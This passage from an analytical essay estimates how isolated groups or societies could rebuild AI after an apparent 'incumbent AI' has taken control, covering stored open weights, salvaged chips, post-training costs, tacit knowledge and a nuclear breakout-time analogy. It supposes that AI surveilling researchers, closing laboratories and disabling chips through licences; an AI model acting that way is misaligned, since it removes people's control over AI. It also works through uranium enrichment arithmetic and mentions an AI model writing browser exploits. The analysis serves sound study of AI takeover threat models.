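Even if copies survive somewhere, a particular group may not have one. If 2,500 copies of R1 were spread evenly over the world's population, about one in 3,300 groups of a thousand people would have a copy. About one group in five would have Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, if one in a hundred of its downloads left a copy. A group that planned ahead could make sure it had both models.

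### Software to run the weights

Besides the weights, a group needs a program to run them, the model's tokeniser (which converts text into tokens) and settings such as the number of layers. Several free programs can run most open-weight models. One of them, llama.cpp, works on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards, and its file format keeps the weights, tokeniser and settings together.

Drivers for Nvidia's chips are more likely to be missing. They have to match both the chip and the operating system, and people normally download them as needed. Unencrypted disks in a salvaged server would usually contain a working set. A group with no program to run the model could write one if it knew the model's design. Karpathy's llama2.c runs one of Meta's models with about 700 lines of code, but a program for a model as complicated as R1 would be longer and probably slow at first.

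In 2020 the code-hosting company GitHub stored a snapshot of public software on film in a disused mine in Svalbard. The snapshot is too old to contain any software written for R1.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The best stored open-weight model would be somewhat worse than the best model that existed when people lost access to new ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI used its index of combined benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

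The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers can train for public benchmarks, which may make open models' lag look shorter than it is.

The lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest closed models may be. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then, the best closed model already scored 60.

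Open models improved considerably that summer. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Kimi K3 a score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, above the 57 of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that made closed models profitable. A group with weights from late 2026 would therefore have a much better assistant than one with R1.

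These lags compare released models. The incumbent AI could be a stronger model that its company hasn't released, so it could be much more than four months of progress ahead of the best stored model.

### The lag on one gaming card

Many isolated groups would have gaming cards and no data-centre chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, updated that July, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 scored 52. Epoch AI warned that the lag in practical use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

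The lag on benchmarks seems to have stayed within that range or fallen slightly below it. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched versions of GPT-5, then eight months old. Willison reports that by August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with GPT-5.4, so Qwen 3.8 27B, a model for a gaming card, had nearly caught up with the best closed model of five months before.

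That result may be fragile. Artificial Analysis now gives Qwen 3.8 27B a score of 20, apparently because it switched to a harder index. The two scores aren't comparable, but the model does so much worse on the new questions that its first score may have depended partly on the choice of the old ones.

Small models also contain less factual knowledge. On a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, while two versions of GPT-5 scored −10. The small models did better than those versions on some tests of reasoning and carrying out tasks. A settlement might do well with a small model for programming help, but it would need to be more careful when asking for the dose of a drug.

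### Fitting a large model into little memory

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. A simple method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale factor *s*. It then replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*, so that

*w* ≈ *s* × *q*.

Four bits can represent 16 values of *q*, such as the integers from −8 to 7. If *s* is 0.02, a weight of 0.051 is stored as *q* = 3 and read back as 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The scale factors also take up space, so a 4-bit file is often about a tenth larger than it would be at exactly four bits per weight.

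Most models perform almost as well with their weights stored at 8 bits each, slightly worse at 4, and usually much worse below 3. Some developers now train their models to work at 4 bits, which avoids most of the loss. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the larger one, with about 120 billion weights, fits on a single H100.

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic per token than other models of the same size, but no less memory. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic as a model one eighteenth its size. But the next token may need a different 37 billion, so all the weights must be stored where the chip can reach them quickly.

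For one user, the speed mostly depends on how fast the machine can read the weights:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the weights used for each token.

An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. Qwen 3.8 27B uses all 27 billion of its weights for every token, so with 4-bit weights the card could produce at most 74 tokens a second. The limit would be nine times as high for a mixture-of-experts model that used 3 billion weights per token. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese software company, recommends mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights for home use. It measured 108 tokens a second with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using a technique that guesses several tokens ahead.

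R1 is too large for a gaming card, but it can run on a computer with enough ordinary memory. In January 2025 an engineer, Matthew Carrigan, described a machine that ran R1 at 8 bits per weight without a graphics card. It had 768 gigabytes of memory, cost about $6,000 and produced 6 to 8 tokens a second, roughly as fast as a person reads. A computer can also read the weights from a solid-state drive, but at 5 gigabytes a second and 4 bits per weight, R1 would take almost 4 seconds per token, or about an hour for a thousand-token answer.

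Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, could hold even DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits. That would leave about 400 gigabytes for the key-value cache, the data the model stores about the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

### What a stored model can do for a group

A group with the weights can skip pre-training, which took 2.8 million chip-hours for R1's base model. DeepSeek says turning the base model into R1 took another 147,000, or about 5% as much.

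The model also contains, imperfectly, much of the knowledge in its training text, so people could use it to learn programming or how to repair a power supply. It can write and correct code, which would help a group with few engineers. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. That is skilled work, but far from designing a new kind of AI. If the stored model were good enough at research, sixteen H100s running it could do the work of many AI researchers.

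The group could also use a stored model to write training text. If sixteen H100s ran R1 at a tenth of their rated speed, they would produce nearly 2 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for post-training that may need only a few billion. Writing as much text as DeepSeek used for pre-training, 14.8 trillion tokens, would take more than 20 years. The text would also contain R1's mistakes, so the group would do better to save a large collection of human text along with the weights.

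### The cost of post-training

Fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make answers like a set of good examples more likely. Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used on R1, makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Distillation is often fine-tuning on answers that a stronger model wrote.

The runs in the next table all date from 2025, and their developers published how many chips each run used. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

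| Model | Post-training | Chip-hours | Time on sixteen H100s | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers | 7 | 26 minutes | 27% to 57% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | reinforcement learning | 3,800 (A100s) | 3 days | 29% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 147,000 | just over a year | 16% to 80% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | three more weeks of reinforcement learning | 113,000 | 10 months | up about 5 points |

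The training time for s1-32B needs no conversion, because researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained it on sixteen H100s. They generated the worked answers with a Google model. Part of the gain came from having s1-32B generate more reasoning before answering.

DeepSeek says R1's post-training cost $294,000. If its chips ran at 20% of their rated speed, this stage took about 10²³ FLOP, the limit on post-training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

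Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to repeat DeepSeek's method, since ordinary training of R1 would need nearly 11 terabytes. A cheaper method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each large grid of weights *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

*B* and *A* are long, thin grids. If *W* has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it contains 49 million weights. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the correction contains 224,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many. The program can keep *W* at 4 bits while it trains the correction. R1 would then fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, though with less room for long answers. LoRA often works about as well as ordinary fine-tuning for teaching a narrow skill, but it does worse when the model has to learn a lot of new information.

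Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a larger improvement than reinforcement learning for the same effort. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, it scored 47% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same model on R1's answers, it scored 73%. Survivors could use their strongest model to improve smaller ones in this way, which would be a good use of gaming cards. They could not improve the strongest model this way, because they would have no better model to distil from.

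### Whether weights are a seed for something stronger

Qwen2.5-32B is a convenient test of how far post-training can take a fixed base model, because several teams worked on it. Epoch AI collected the scores below. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro depends more on general knowledge.

| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
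| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | September 2024 | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 56 | 65 | 32 |
| The same base, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 59 | 76 | 48 |
| Qwen3 32B, with new pre-training | April 2025 | 67 | 80 | 44 |

The index score nearly doubled in six months, to just under the 52 that OpenAI's o1 scored. Anyone who judged the base model by its first release would have badly underestimated it. But the knowledge score rose by only six points, and the next month OpenAI released o3, which scored 67 on the index. Alibaba had by then moved to a new base model, so nobody knows how much more the old one could have improved.

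DeepSeek kept building on one base model for longer. Its updated R1, released in May 2025, scores 142.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3.2, developed from the same original weights and released that December, scores 146.5. The gain of about 4 points is approximate because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. Over roughly the same period, the best OpenAI score rose from 147.3 to 154.2. V3.2 took about 5% more training compute in total. That figure may be too low, since DeepSeek has said it now spends more than 10% of the cost of pre-training on reinforcement learning.

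Moonshot developed Kimi K2 further with more pre-training. The score rose from 145.6 for Kimi K2 Thinking to 148.2 for K2.5, but Epoch AI's estimate of total training compute also rose, from 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need eight years to supply the extra compute.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared trained models with their base models in 2025, allowing each many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *a* of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

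1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that this training had made the models more likely to find answers on the first try that the base models could already find with repeated attempts.

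A team at Nvidia replied by training a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made. So reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, but the clearest examples are logic puzzles that a program can generate and check in the thousands.

There is also evidence of a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in a study led from Meta in 2025, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how scores rise with the compute *C* spent on reinforcement learning. This curve fitted well:

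*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*½/*C*)^*B*).

The score starts at *R*₀ and approaches a maximum of *R*ₘₐₓ. *C*½ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, using ten times *C*½ achieves 91% of the gain, and a hundred times achieves 99%. Better methods and larger models both raised the maximum. A group with fixed weights and methods would therefore get most of the benefit early, then need a new method or base model to improve much further. DeepSeek similarly wrote in its R1 paper that going much further might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

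A stored model could still lead to a stronger AI if it helped people find the new idea. Reinforcement learning improves a model fastest where checking answers takes little compute, as in mathematics. Checking ideas for a better AI takes much more, so the group would again depend on how many experiments its chips could run.

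## The people and know-how needed to rebuild AI

A group can use salvaged chips and stored weights only if someone in it knows how. The number of skilled people it needs depends on which of the four tasks it attempts, and each task also requires the skills needed for the earlier ones.

| Task | Additional work | Rough number of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Run a stored model | installing software, repairing servers, maintaining power and cooling | 2 to 5 |
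| Improve it | adapting training code, choosing examples, testing the results | 5 to 10 |
| Train a comparable model | filtering trillions of tokens, splitting the model among chips, keeping a run going for months | 20 to 200 |
| Build a rival AI | designing experiments, finding new methods | unknown |

These numbers are guesses, though the sizes of real projects partly support the second and third. A system administrator and an electrician could probably keep two servers running, and a sensible group would train a substitute for each. The last task is different because someone has to decide which ideas to test in small models and judge whether the results would hold in a large one. No past project shows how many people it would take to get from that work to a rival AI.

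### How many people real projects used

The table below lists models in order of training compute, estimated at 6 FLOP per weight in use per token.

| Model | People named | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 1.9 billion weights (2025) | 1 main developer | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| GPT-J (2021) | 2 | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| TinyLlama (2024) | 4 | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | about 40 | 10²³ FLOP |
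| OPT-175B (2022) | 19 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 200 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | over 500 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

According to Willison, Karpathy's nanochat covers every stage of building a chatbot, from splitting text into tokens to running a chat window, in about 8,000 lines of code. Anyone who rents eight H100s can train its 1.9-billion-weight model by running one script for about 33 hours.

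The TinyLlama project is the closest match to a group with sixteen H100s. Four people at a university in Singapore trained the model on sixteen A100s in about three months. It has only 1.1 billion weights, so it is far weaker than R1, but the project shows that a few people can manage a long training run on two servers' worth of chips.

Lists of names are an imperfect measure of the labour involved. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and business staff, and many people on such lists worked on the project only part of the time. But the lists leave out nearly everyone who wrote the underlying software or maintained the data centre. GPT-J's two developers, for example, used chips that Google kept running. Survivors could copy the software, but they would have to maintain the machines themselves.

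### What developers publish and what they keep secret

Open-weight developers usually publish much less than another team would need to repeat their work. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its methods, but did not release the training text or most of the training code. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size, its training compute and how the company assembled the training data. Frontier laboratories have since disclosed little more about their main models.

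A fully open project also publishes the materials for making the model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights. Its developers released copies from every major stage of training, along with the training code and settings, the data mixture and the tests they used. The best fully open models are fairly good for their size. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its base model with 32 billion weights came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and programming. But that model is about a twentieth the size of R1, and no one has published a complete recipe for a model like R1 at full size.

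Some projects also publish their mistakes. Meta released the logbook in which its engineers recorded daily problems while training OPT-175B, an early open copy of GPT-3. Hardware faults forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the model suddenly got worse, they went back to an earlier copy and made the training program change the weights in smaller steps. Marin, an open project started at Stanford, publishes its failed experiments as well as its successful ones.

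*OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a free library for training small language models. Seven contributors maintain it, and it has readable code and a beginners' course. The course is on a website, so survivors could use it only if somebody had saved a copy. Training text would also have to be saved in advance. Olmo 3's main training mix contains nearly 6 trillion tokens, or about 24 terabytes of plain text, and far fewer people are likely to have that on a disk at home than the weights of a popular model.

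### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Even a complete set of files might not be enough to rebuild AI. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and nobody passed on the designers' skills, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. People could still build them, but they would have to redo much of the original work.

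The argument depends on a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can't fully put into words. People acquire tacit knowledge by practising, often alongside someone who already has it, and it can die out if everyone stops practising for long enough. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, suggests that a gap of about two generations would be enough.

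MacKenzie and Spinardi's first piece of evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original atomic bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after it was first planned, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

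They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so they needed judgement to know when to trust the programs. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and given up. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

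The third piece of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years. The British first planned a nuclear research centre with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000.

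Those times don't measure the value of skill very well, because both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and concede that a later group would know that a bomb is possible, could learn related skills in other industries and might find a simpler design. When they wrote, every other country that had tested a bomb seemed to have succeeded on its first attempt, which is hard to explain if the missing skills were so important. But most analysts think North Korea's first test, held later, in 2006, partly failed.

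### Later criticism and counter-evidence

The strongest counter-evidence comes from an experiment that predates the article. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in three years, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Archive's 2003 account reports that participants later told journalists that officials had said the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But the physicists only had to design a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that this is a long way from making the nuclear material, shaping the parts and assembling them safely.

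In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), Michael Dennis, a historian of science, thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but probably doesn't stop it. He also shows that engineers can build a skill into a machine. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once worked only when one gifted technician in each laboratory did it, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

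Machines don't always make up for missing skills. Iraq bought software and specialised furnaces, presses and cameras for its nuclear programme, but had no bomb after about fifteen years. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 also set the programme back.

Nick Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. An incumbent AI that closed the AI laboratories would affect knowledge, materials and institutions at once.

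### Why AI skills should be easier to recover

Far more of the knowledge needed to build AI is stored in files than is the case for nuclear weapons. No two plutonium castings are quite alike, and workers in weapons plants learned to fill gaps in the specifications, whereas a copied program is identical to the original. If survivors have the code, data and settings for a training run, they can repeat it and get a model about as good as the original, although rounding differences between chips may keep the weights from matching exactly.

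Software has also taken over skilled work, much as the PCR machine did. Researchers used to work out by hand how each weight affected a model's errors. PyTorch, the free software that nanochat uses, now does this automatically.

People learning AI can also recover from mistakes much more easily than bomb designers could. A nuclear test destroys the bomb and most of the instruments near it, and politics and cost kept tests rare. A beginner can train a tiny language model on a gaming card overnight, inspect every number in it and try again the next day. OpenAI has run a six-month programme to turn people from other fields into AI researchers, far less than the five to ten years a bomb designer needed. Its participants were highly selected and had experts to teach them, so survivors would probably take longer.

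A stored model could answer many of their questions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that language models can also work out the unwritten rules behind experts' decisions and teach them to novices. The method needs records of what the experts did, so logbooks such as Meta's could become more useful than their writers intended. A model could learn little this way about methods that frontier laboratories never published.

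These advantages are greatest for small models. Training R1 on sixteen H100s would take 20 years, so a group with that hardware couldn't learn to manage a run of that size through repeated attempts. It would have to rely on written advice and on experience with smaller runs, which don't always have the same problems, as Moonshot found with the Muon optimiser.

Choosing what to try next is probably the hardest skill to write down. In 2025, according to press reports, Meta offered some AI researchers pay worth more than $100 million. That suggests a few people have knowledge that even a company with plenty of chips and engineers finds hard to replace. But the pay doesn't show how much of their value is tacit. Some of it may be trade secrets they could explain in an afternoon.

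The physical skills do not disappear either. Survivors would have to diagnose failing power supplies, solder connectors and keep dust out of servers. Electronics repairers and mechanics already do similar work, so these skills are much more widespread than bomb design ever was.

### Whether skill or hardware is scarcer

In case (a), an intact society that the incumbent AI watches, there are plenty of skilled people and plenty of know-how. But only a small number of people, perhaps several thousand, have experience with the largest training runs, and their names appear on papers and company records. An incumbent AI might find it easier to watch them than to watch millions of chips. Watching them would work less well against a project that needed only a new idea and a gaming graphics card, because far more people could attempt it.

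Hardware is scarcer in case (b), where a large society gets no new chips. It can train new programmers every year, but the number of chips keeps falling. If skills take two generations to die out and most chips fail within twenty years, the hardware disappears first. Some experience with very large training runs might be lost sooner, once the society has too few working chips to attempt one.

For the isolated group in case (c), chance matters more. The world has roughly 30 to 50 million software developers, so an average group of a thousand people would have about four to six. If a million people have trained a neural network of some kind and 5,000 have worked on the largest runs, about one group in eight would have someone from the first set and one in 1,600 would have someone from the second. Nobody has counted either set, so these proportions could easily be several times too high or too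 low.

Most such groups would have neither AI chips nor anyone who had trained a large model. For the first three tasks, hardware is still harder to get than know-how. A few programmers with textbooks and a stored model could probably learn to fine-tune it within a year or two, but studying would not get them an H100. For a rival AI, know-how may be harder to get. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card could run a human-level AI, many groups already have enough hardware to run one, but no expert today knows how to build it.

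The estimate of a year or two is untested. Most people who learn to train models have working computers, the internet and other engineers to ask. Researchers could test the estimate with an AI version of the Livermore experiment, giving a few programmers with no AI experience some old servers, a disk of saved files and no internet connection. The experiment would cost far less than a nuclear programme, but no one seems to have published one.

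## Nuclear latency and breakout time as a comparison

Survivors with chips, stored weights and a few programmers might be able to build a rival AI. Governments have long had a similar problem with countries that could build a nuclear bomb but haven't, and analysts have ways to estimate how close such a country is to having one.

### Countries that could build a bomb

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build a nuclear bomb without having built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012, only ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. It treats a country as latent if it has had a plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, because these materials are the hardest part of a bomb to get. An earlier index, which scored countries on general science and industry, gave Colombia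 and Peru its highest score in 2001, though neither could make the materials. Judging survivors by their number of programmers would similarly overstate their ability to build a rival AI if they had no chips.

Latency can be useful in itself. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent countries are less likely to become targets in military disputes. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) argues that countries can bargain with the threat of building a bomb, but only if they have neither too little latency nor too much. A country with too little can't make the threat believable. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) explains that a country with too much has trouble convincing others that it will hold back. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) describes Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed, since they could build a bomb quickly and few people suspect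 them of doing so.

Latency can also invite an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, although Iran had no bomb.

### How long one bomb's worth of uranium takes

A country's breakout time usually means the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes it as the time to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, given the country's declared stock and plant capacity. This definition leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon, which adds months, or perhaps more than a year.

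Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the type a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Thousands of centrifuges in sequence repeat this until the concentration of uranium-235 is high enough. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU:

*S* = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*).

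*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of the product, the waste and the starting material in kilograms, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

is zero for an even mixture of the two types and rises as the mixture gets closer to pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238.

One bomb needs 27.8 kg of product, because 90% of that is 25 kg. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the plant uses 6,062 kg of natural uranium and discards 6,035 kg. The work is

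27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Each does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so together they do about 4,550, and one bomb's worth takes

5,360 / 4,550 ≈ 1.2 years.

The same centrifuges would need much less time if Iran already had enough partly enriched uranium:

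| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67%, for power stations | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 20%, for research reactors | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium is removing uranium-238, and most of the removal happens early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26, at 20% it has four, and at 60% it has fewer than one. A plant has therefore done almost two thirds of the work by 3.67% and nearly 98% of it by 60%.

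For this reason the deal also limited what Iran could store. It could keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67%, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Starting with that stock would save about 940 SWU and cut the time from 14 months to just under 12. Governments used more detailed models, but this simple calculation comes close to the deal's target of at least a year. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months.

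The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

### A breakout time for AI

A similar formula for a rival AI would be

*T* = (*C* − *E*) / *A* + *R*,

where *C* is the training compute that the rival requires, *E* is the compute already embodied in stored weights, *A* is the compute available each year, and *R* is the time for research and repairs. Stored weights take the place of partly enriched uranium, and chips take the place of centrifuges.

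Nobody knows *C*, so suppose it is 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and that *R* is two years. Both numbers are invented. The table assumes 40% utilisation for sixteen H100s at one site and 20% for 20,000 spread across many sites.

| Chips | Compute per year | Without stored weights | With R1's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 52 years | 32 years |
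| 20,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years and 29 days | 2 years and 17 days |

The weights save the larger society only twelve days, and nearly all of its breakout time is spent on research. They save the small group 20 years, but it still couldn't finish. If 9% of its chips failed each year, all of its chips would have failed long before they completed the remaining computation.

If the rival needed only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training it on sixteen H100s would take 25 years without R1's weights and five years with them, or about seven with chip failures included. In that case, the chips could finish the run only if the group had the weights. Stored weights, like stored uranium, save the largest share of the work when they are already close to the goal.

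The subtraction is approximate. Nobody has to repeat the separative work that went into a kilogram of enriched uranium, but the compute that went into R1 helps only as far as the new AI can build on R1. A group that continued training R1 would keep most of the benefit. If it instead trained a larger model from scratch, it could use R1 to write training text, which would save less compute. R1 might save nothing if the rival needed a brain-like design of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

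*C* and *E* must also be based on the same training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after three years people could match R1 with 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. *E* should then be that amount, even though DeepSeek used 27 times as much. But a stored model that could do research would also shorten *R*, which might matter more than the compute it embodied.

### Who has applied the comparison to AI

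Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares computing power with enriched uranium in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce in large amounts. He thinks chips are easier to control because manufacturers can build locks into them. A chip could stop working outside an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or need a new licence after a certain number of FLOP. An incumbent AI that inherited control of the licensing could disable chips it had never found by not renewing their licences.

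Aguirre would limit the total compute behind any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty. He accepts that better algorithms may force governments to lower the limit, or may make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

*AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, applies the Iran deal's design to an AI pause. It proposes setting the pause's ceiling at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous abilities. It favours aiming for three years and getting one over aiming for one year and getting four months. Governments could allow stronger models if they set lower chip limits. A pause that allowed GPT-6, for example, might need a chip limit half as high as one that allowed only a weaker model. The post leans towards destroying the weights of the strongest closed models, but notes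 that this would set developers back no further than the best open-weight model.

Uranium gets easier to enrich as the level of enrichment rises, much as each better AI model speeds up work on the next. Going from 60% to 90% takes about a fortieth of the work of reaching 90% from natural uranium. The post treats this acceleration as a difference between AI and uranium, which is true of the quantity of enriched uranium, since having half of what a bomb needs doesn't make the other half any quicker to produce.

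Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time as a possible weakness of MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty lets existing chips keep running, so a country that decided to break it might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and their supply chain instead, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and are optimistic that monitoring and enforcement would be enough.

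A country that had chips but nowhere to run them would fall between those two situations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites construction times as a guide to how much notice a country should give before leaving a treaty. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12.

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) applies the idea of latency to Europe's access to AI. It proposes that Europe maintain the engineers, data, shared computing power and open-weight models it would need to build a "good enough" AI if it lost access to the best ones. It also proposes that governments agree in advance on what would count as such a crisis. Europe would be adapting open models or training one below the frontier, which is far easier than building a rival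 to a superintelligence.

### Where chips and weights differ from uranium

Inspectors can weigh uranium, so if a store should contain 500 kg and contains 450, they know 50 kg is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, and one copy can supply any number of groups. An incumbent AI might therefore have to assume that every group it found had the best open-weight model, much as inspectors would have to assume that every group had uranium enriched to 60% if anyone could download it. People who wanted to reassure the AI could hand over their chips, but they couldn't prove they had no copy of the weights. By Volpe's reasoning, that would make it hard for them to bargain.

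The work needed to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium also stays the same, at 5,360 SWU, even though newer centrifuges do several times as much work as an IR-1. Better chips likewise raise *A* in the AI formula, but better methods also lower *C*. In the example with sixteen H100s, training from scratch took 50 years. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a run that began three years later would take less than two years. At the 1.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for very small runs, it would take 23 years. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends lowering treaty thresholds as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

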